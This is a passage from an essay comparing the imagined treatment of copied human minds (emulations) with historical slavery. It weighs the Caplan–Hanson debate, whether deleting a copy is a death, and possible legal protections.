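Both predictions could be true of the same copy, which might be well rested but terrified. The balance between them depends on which treatment gets the most work out of someone in a short time, and writers on emulations disagree about that.

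Some copies would have a little protection because replacing them would mean losing what they had learned. Suppose a copy has worked for three years in a specialised job and is slowly breaking down from stress. Its owner may have a saved state from five minutes ago, but that state contains nearly all of the damage. To undo the damage, he would have to restore a state from months or years ago and lose what the copy had learned since then.

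That loss might not be enough to change his behaviour, though. In the earlier invented example, an owner chose the milder regime only if a replacement cost more than 80, or four years of a worker's output under that regime. With the same figures, he would choose it for a copy only if what the copy had learned since the last undamaged state was worth more than four years' output. Very few short-lived copies could learn that much.

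### Is ending a copy a death?

When a prisoner died of scurvy at a railroad stockade, someone had clearly died, but it is much less clear how to count the copies in the illustration. Keeping one worker's place filled around the clock with 12-minute copies would mean ending 120 of them a day, or about 44,000 a year. The mortality of that workforce might be extremely high or close to zero, depending on whether ending a copy counts as a death.

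Hanson expects emulations to think of a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, quotes him comparing the loss of a copy to erasing software. He says that losing every copy of a trained emulation might be a great loss, but losing one made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss".

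A philosophical argument for this draws on Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, such as memories, intentions and character that carry over time. A 12-minute copy shares almost all of these with the other copies from the same saved state. Shulman notes that on views like this, deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking.

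Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A little over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But Shulman points out that the question is about someone who comes after the original. The person who steps out remembers everything up to the moment of destruction. If an owner ends a copy this afternoon and starts another from this morning's state, the new copy won't remember the first copy's afternoon. So someone could expect to survive the machine and still think that the first copy dies.

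The opposing view is that the ending of any copy is a death. Reason's reviewer objects that each short-lived copy would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity, and expects many to resist. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls turning off a copy "in a sense killing a person". A copy about to end might take little comfort from knowing that others with the same childhood memories would still be running.

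These views differ partly over whether death is bad because it destroys memories and plans or because it takes away someone's future. The online post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes 100 simulations of our world running in perfect sync. Their operator is short of money and could shut down all but one. This would destroy no memories, because the remaining simulation would contain them all, but the people in the other 99 would lose their futures. Restarting a worker is different because the new copy gets the running time the old one would have had, so the total amount of experience stays about the same. Anyone who thinks something terrible has happened in that case must think it matters who has the experience.

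Perhaps the moral loss from ending a copy grows as the copy becomes more different from the others. Ending it would then matter very little after 12 minutes and a great deal after ten years. But Hanson says it isn't clear whether a copy's identity fades gradually or in sudden steps as copies grow apart, so the loss might not grow smoothly. If identity fades gradually, the owner's financial loss would grow along with the moral one, because a copy that had run longer would usually have learned more. There is no reason to expect the two losses to be equal, though, because the owner would count only the learning he could sell.

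An owner could also store a copy's final state instead of deleting it. That would be closer to suspending someone indefinitely than to killing them, provided somebody eventually ran the copy again. Hanson thinks copies could also retire cheaply by running very slowly. A retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about a thousandth as much per year as one running at human speed.

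The copies' views on ending would matter to the owner because fear could reduce their output. If each copy lost six minutes' work to dread, k would rise from 0.001 to about 0.1, and the owner's average output would fall from 0.99 to 0.90. He would therefore prefer to copy people who did not mind ending. Shulman expects competition to favour groups of copies that willingly sacrifice themselves for a shared aim.

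If most working copies said that being shut down was no great loss, that would be weak evidence that it was true, because owners would have chosen copies that believed it. The original person's consent might not mean much either. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* expects that some people would agree to be copied with hardly any assurances about what happened to the copy, because they wouldn't regard it as themselves.

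### Rearing, sex ratios and seasoning

A plantation owner rearing workers had to support each child for years. An owner of emulations would train one and copy it. Shulman imagines owners teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the ones that did best as the basis for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Training costs would include the unsuccessful copies, much as rearing costs included the upkeep of children who died.

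The delay that made rearing children expensive would also shrink. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation could live through 14 years in about five days. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double at least once a month, so interest rates might be very high. But even if money doubled every month, five days of interest would add only about 6 percent to the cost of training, compared with the 50 percent that 14 years of interest at 6 percent a year added to the cost of rearing a child.

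Copied workers would not come from births, so the ratio of men to women would no longer affect the size of the workforce. An owner could run as many copies as his hardware allowed without having to keep buying more. Natural decrease, the excess of deaths over births, would therefore no longer be a meaningful measure. In the Caribbean, outsiders could treat it as a rough warning that something was badly wrong, even though it reflected low births as well as high deaths. They could not get the same warning from the number of running copies, because an owner could keep that number constant by replacing every copy he ended.

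The closest thing to seasoning would be the first attempts to get a newly scanned mind to work as an emulation. Hanson thought in 1994 that most early versions would probably go mad or attempt suicide because their brain models were not quite good enough. Even a good emulation would probably do the same without some connection to the outside world. But once one version had adapted, the owner could save its state and start every later copy from there. A planter risked losing some of the people he bought from every slave ship, whereas an owner of emulations would put many test copies through this process at the beginning and might never have to repeat it.

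### The asset worth protecting

Suppose each of a million copies earns its owner $1,000 a year more than it costs to run. If one breaks down, he loses the few moments it takes to start another, plus whatever the copy had learned. If he loses the only saved state for starting new copies, he can't replace them as they break down, and he could eventually lose $1 billion a year. He would therefore spend heavily to protect the saved state and very little to protect any one copy.

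An owner would especially want to keep saved states from early in an emulation's life, because Hanson expects emulated minds to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of their own experience. The owner could then go back to a younger state and train it for different work.

Owners could fairly easily prevent accidental loss by storing backups in several places. But a thief could steal any backup or running copy. Shulman thinks the incentive for piracy would be greater than for any software today, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of businesses' costs. The thief would get a trained worker without paying for the scan or the training, and could make as many copies as he had hardware to run. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of a person might torture millions of copies into working as slaves.

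This gives an owner a reason to keep thieves away from his copies, which would protect them, but it could also give him a reason to destroy them. Hanson suggested that emulations might choose physical bodies whose skulls would self-destruct if anyone broke in. An owner could impose a similar system and delete every copy on a computer at the first sign of an intruder. He would lose very little by ending a copy to keep its saved state out of someone else's hands, whereas a planter could not protect his investment in a worker by killing him.

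## Would owners treat cheap copies worse than costly slaves?

An owner would lose very little by mistreating a copy, but he might not gain anything either. The George Mason University economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson debated how owners would treat emulated minds on their blogs in the summer of 2016, after Hanson published *The Age of Em*. Caplan thought owners would enslave most emulations and use fear to make them work, but Hanson thought they would seldom have reason to.

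Caplan hardly mentions the cost of replacing a worker in his argument. Cheap copying matters there mainly because an owner could choose one person, run only copies of that person, and find out exactly how much that person can do.

### Caplan's argument

Caplan set out his reasoning in five steps:

1. Most people will not see emulations as human, and neither will their legal systems.
2. At first, humans will choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they will simply follow their own interests.
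3. Apart from such barriers, owners have only one selfish reason not to enslave workers, which is that they don't know how much each worker can do.
4. Copying removes this ignorance. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see what they achieve. He can then demand as much from every other copy and inflict horrible pain on any that fall short.
5. Humans will probably stay in control. Kinder treatment will cost more as the number of emulations grows, and workers bred for docility are unlikely to rebel.

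Caplan doesn't think emulations would be conscious, so he calls this a great outcome, in which humans would be fabulously rich and the copies would feel no pain. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and if they are right, the outcome Caplan describes would be an atrocity.

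Whether copies are conscious doesn't change the forecast, which depends on how they behave. If a copy works harder when its owner threatens it, he has a reason to threaten it whether or not it feels anything. But people's beliefs about consciousness do affect the forecast, because the more people agree with Caplan that copies aren't conscious, the fewer will object to what owners do.

Caplan predicts that the workers would be docile, which partly undercuts his prediction that they would suffer pain. He points out that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" because docile slaves were more profitable, since owners didn't have to spend resources on torturing and scaring them. By the same reasoning, an owner who had copied a willing worker would seldom need to torture the copies.

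### Would people care?

Caplan (2016) thinks sympathy greatly influences how people treat each other. He believes the United States would not enslave Canada even if doing so were profitable. But he expects people to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as people learn that someone is a machine. A commenter, Kenny, replied with a short story about a robot that shrieks when hit, leaving the human character racked with guilt. Both examples are fiction, so they are weak evidence of how real people would respond to a worker who could plead with them.

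Atlantic slavery is better evidence, though it is mixed. Planters lived among the people they enslaved, talked to them every day and still worked many of them to death. But Parliament eventually abolished the slave trade and then slavery, for the benefit of people most of its members had never met.

Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, 18 years after Wilberforce's speech of 1789, and enslaved people in its colonies waited another 31 years for full freedom. Copies running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18,000 years during an 18-year wait for a similar ban. Even if the public changed its mind within a year, the copies would have endured 1,000 years of whatever their owners chose to do.

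### What test copies would reveal

Poor information about workers' abilities limits how far an owner can push them. As Caplan points out, an owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 percent of his workers.

Suppose the most cotton a person can pick in a day ranges evenly from 100 to 200 pounds across workers. A quota of 190 pounds would be impossible for 90 percent of them. But if an owner ran 100 copies of someone who could pick 195 pounds, they could all meet the quota. He would get more from each worker and rarely have to carry out his threat to punish those who missed it.

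On American plantations, a single quota for all workers could kill the weakest. Copies of one rested worker would not have this problem because they would be equally strong, but the owner could set the quota so close to their limit that none of them had any slack.

The test works less well where luck affects output. A researcher may work hard for a month and find nothing, and punishing her would not improve her luck the next month. Test copies might also hide what they can do. An owner detects slacking by comparing workers, but identical copies facing the same threat might all hold back by the same amount.

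Peter McCluskey, who had reviewed Hanson's book, raised a different objection in the comments on Caplan's post. He argued that test results would be a good guide only if the work stayed fairly uniform for a long time, as emulations experience it. If a human owner checked on workers once a day, ordinary emulations would experience three or four years between checks. McCluskey compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, a situation in which he said slavery did not work well. Top managers might do millennia of work between checks. He expected a company under substantial human control to lose out to one that gave its emulated managers more discretion.

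This objection is good when the owner reads a report each morning, but weaker for short tasks. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would finish an hour's work in under four seconds, and software could compare its result with those of thousands of other copies.

McCluskey also expected emulated managers to show their workers as much empathy as human managers do. But the overseers of absentee Caribbean planters had an incentive to drive workers hard, and an emulated manager rewarded for output would have the same incentive. He might sympathise with other emulations, but the owner could choose a manager who didn't. Caplan notes that slave owners picked field overseers for their lack of sympathy.

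### Does fear work for skilled jobs?

If frightened people do worse work, an owner has a reason to treat them well even when replacing them costs nothing. Hanson argued in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. His later Overcoming Bias post on slavery described several ways of controlling a slave. Under "full control", the owner decides what the slave does and enforces it with pain, as with people who rowed galleys or picked cotton. Under "mixed control", which Hanson says was more common in domestic service and in jobs that required judgement or creativity, the slave makes many detailed decisions, rarely suffers pain and keeps some of what he earns. He expects most emulations to have complex jobs, so full control would suit few of them.

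Caplan replied that research on motivating workers deals with people who are free to quit. His main example of terror working on people who couldn't quit is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists built a bomb quickly and feared execution if they failed. But American scientists had already built one without that threat, so it's hard to tell how much the fear contributed.

Hanson pointed out that Soviet and Nazi forced labourers were not known for their productivity. Caplan agreed, but said the main aim of the camps was to crush hated enemies. The history of Monowitz supports him on this, so low output in the camps is weak evidence about how much an owner who wanted only profit could get by coercion.

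John Hare, who commented on another of Caplan's posts, had employed the same man as a prisoner on work release and later as a free worker. Hare found him less productive as a prisoner, because the man couldn't risk disagreeing with his boss when any complaint might send him back to jail. This is a neat comparison, but it involves only one man, who also had more experience by the time he was free.

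Caplan and Hanson also disagree about why some enslaved people fared better than field workers. Hanson says in *My Caplan Turing Test* that owners were less harsh to people in complex jobs because harshness would have earned the owners little extra. Caplan thinks owners were kinder to domestic slaves because they saw them every day, and to artisans and city slaves because they couldn't tell how much these people could produce. Skilled copies would keep this protection if Hanson is right but lose it if Caplan is, because their owner might never see them and could measure their abilities precisely.

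Even if skilled workers need rewards, an owner of copies might be able to promise rewards without ever giving them. An enslaved man saving to buy his freedom would probably stop trying if his owner kept cheating him, and others would hear about it. But an owner could promise a copy a long retirement, delete it when the job was done, and make the same promise to the next copy, which would have no memory of what happened to the first.

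Bostrom and Shulman add that experiments on exact copies could reveal a mind's psychological weaknesses, which someone could exploit in every other copy. An owner could test 1,000 lies and use the most effective one. But a copy that knew this was possible might not believe anything its owner said, so an owner who needed its trust might have to let someone else guarantee his promises.

### One original is enough

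Hanson expects the first people scanned to be in a strong position. He argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that, because the scan would destroy their brains, either they expect decent treatment or someone kills them against their will. He imagines well-paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery, and few such people would agree to become slaves.

But Hanson also concedes that if slavery were legal and someone enslaved even one productive emulation, copies of it could fill a whole sector of the economy. Caribbean planters needed a constant supply of captives, which a government could cut off by stopping the ships. An owner of emulations would need to steal only one person, and preventing later thefts would not help that person's copies.

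Suppose 1,000 people become emulations, and thieves have a 0.5 percent chance of eventually stealing a saved state of each one. On average the thieves would get five, and the chance that they get at least one is over 99 percent. Owners could copy five skilled emulations to make as many workers as they had hardware to run, whereas five captives would have been almost useless to Jamaica's planters.

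The person being copied might even be willing. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson predicts that some emulations would offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready to do any task. If one person in a billion would accept any terms, there are about eight such people alive today, and employers would need only one with useful skills. Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is a reliable safeguard, because an unusually compliant person could copy himself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers.

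Hanson argues that when copies are so easy to supply, what matters is whether slavery is the more efficient way to get a job done. He doubts that docile workers would be more efficient, and says in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are not remotely "robot-like". He also argues that docility would be a top priority only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, in which case free workers would be a better bargain.

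In this second argument, Hanson overestimates the cost of selecting for docility. An owner would have to find a docile and talented person only once, so the search could be worthwhile even if rebellions were rare. His argument is stronger if docility makes people worse at creative work, as he suspects, because an owner would then have to choose between the best worker and the most obedient one.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe another danger of instant replacement. An owner might erase healthy workers whenever a better edition became available, because he could immediately replace them with complete copies of it. If switching lost him an hour's output and the new edition was 1 percent more productive, he would make up the loss in 100 hours of work. A planter who wanted a better worker could sell the old one, who would go on working for somebody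 else, but nobody would buy an obsolete copy if they could run the newer one on the same hardware.

### Is slavery dying out anyway?

Hanson expects slavery to keep declining. By his figures, about 0.3 percent of the world's people are in slavery today, mostly because of debt. He attributes the decline to moral disapproval, stronger states, fewer wars, better credit markets, growing wealth, automation and more complex jobs. He sees only two trends that favor slavery. It has become easier to monitor workers and to prevent their escape. Both would be easier still if the worker lived inside a computer.

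American slavery was still profitable in 1860, and it took a war and a constitutional amendment to end it. The long decline of slavery is therefore reassuring only if governments would also ban enslaving emulations, and Caplan predicts that they won't.

Hanson's history of the American South also needs correcting, because slave births had overtaken deaths in Maryland and Virginia almost a century before the ban on slave imports. He cites the ban, along with low interest rates and a long peace, to explain why Southern owners raised slaves from birth, and says the ban made owners highly motivated to preserve the plantation industry. Because births overtook deaths so long before the ban, the South is poor evidence that owners become careful once they can't import replacements.

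The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out further mistakes. Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10 percent of the South's population, but Hansen gives figures of 25 percent for Tennessee and 57 percent for South Carolina. This weakens Hanson's argument that slavery has usually been rare even where competition was strong, because it shows that enslaved people could be a majority where the law allowed slavery and the crops suited it. Hanson also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why owners didn't let slaves pay off their price as a debt, though he thought it likelier that full control was more productive. Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped planters buy slaves.

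### Making harm expensive by law

A law can make a worker's death costly even when a replacement is free. Southern mining contractors were more careful because they had to compensate slave owners for deaths. A fine could make an owner of emulations more careful too, but only if the authorities found out what he had done.

In the earlier invented example, the owner chose the milder regime when a death cost him more than 80. If inspectors detect only a fraction q of cases, the fine has to exceed 80/q, or 4,000 when they catch one case in 50. The law would also have to cover serious harm, because people disagree about whether ending a copy is a death.

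Convict leasing shows how such rules can fail. South Carolina's penalty for escapes gave guards a reason to shoot, and its inspectors took months to reach the camp where prisoners were dying of scurvy.

Abuse would be even easier to hide inside a computer. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that governments would need to monitor privately owned hardware, and that digital minds might need something like child protection services. They suggest that an inspector could be a digital mind, which would examine everything, report any crimes and then discard its memories of the visit. Owners could then no longer object that inspections would expose their legitimate secrets.

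International competition could weaken these laws. Shulman argues that strict rules could slow a country's growth so much that less regulated rivals overtook it, and that other countries might drop their own rules to keep up. Britain didn't bring slavery back, even though American planters went on profiting from it for another quarter of a century. But Shulman is imagining economies that double in size every few weeks, so rivals could overtake a country with strict rules much sooner.

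### The right to refuse

People who can still refuse to be scanned can bargain over how others will treat their copies. Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, suggests that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before being created, including when those lives would end. He adds that they would need property rights to stop others from stealing or enslaving them. Someone else would have to enforce these agreements, since a copy running on its owner's computer could not simply leave.

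The end of American slavery shows how much the right to leave can matter. After emancipation, landowners no longer lost a purchase price when a worker died, so the cost of replacing one fell sharply. Yet they could no longer impose the old pace of work, because workers could refuse it. Most formerly enslaved people turned down gang labour even at much higher pay.

This protection is weaker for people who need work too badly to refuse it, such as the Irish labourers who did dangerous jobs on steamboats. With emulations, one such person could undercut everyone else. If 100 brilliant engineers insist on good terms and another, nearly as skilled, is desperate enough to accept bad ones, employers can fill every vacancy with copies of the desperate engineer.

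### Buyers who prefer free workers

Customers could also refuse to buy what enslaved copies produced. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post argued that even a slight preference for free labour might be enough. If wages barely covered running costs, an owner would save almost nothing by enslaving his workers, so the two kinds of labour would sell for nearly the same price. A customer might pay $1,000 for work by enslaved copies or $1,000.01 for work by free ones.

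The price difference was much larger in the past. Jean-Baptiste Say estimated that a free labourer in the West Indies would have cost nearly four times as much as an enslaved one. British manufacturers kept buying slave-grown cotton even after Britain had freed the enslaved people in its own colonies.

The difference would be tiny for emulations only if free copies accepted the same working conditions as enslaved ones. Going by the earlier illustration of restarting tired copies, customers might have to pay nearly three times as much for workers who slept and kept their memories. They would also need a reliable way to tell which kind of worker had done the job, because the finished work might look identical.
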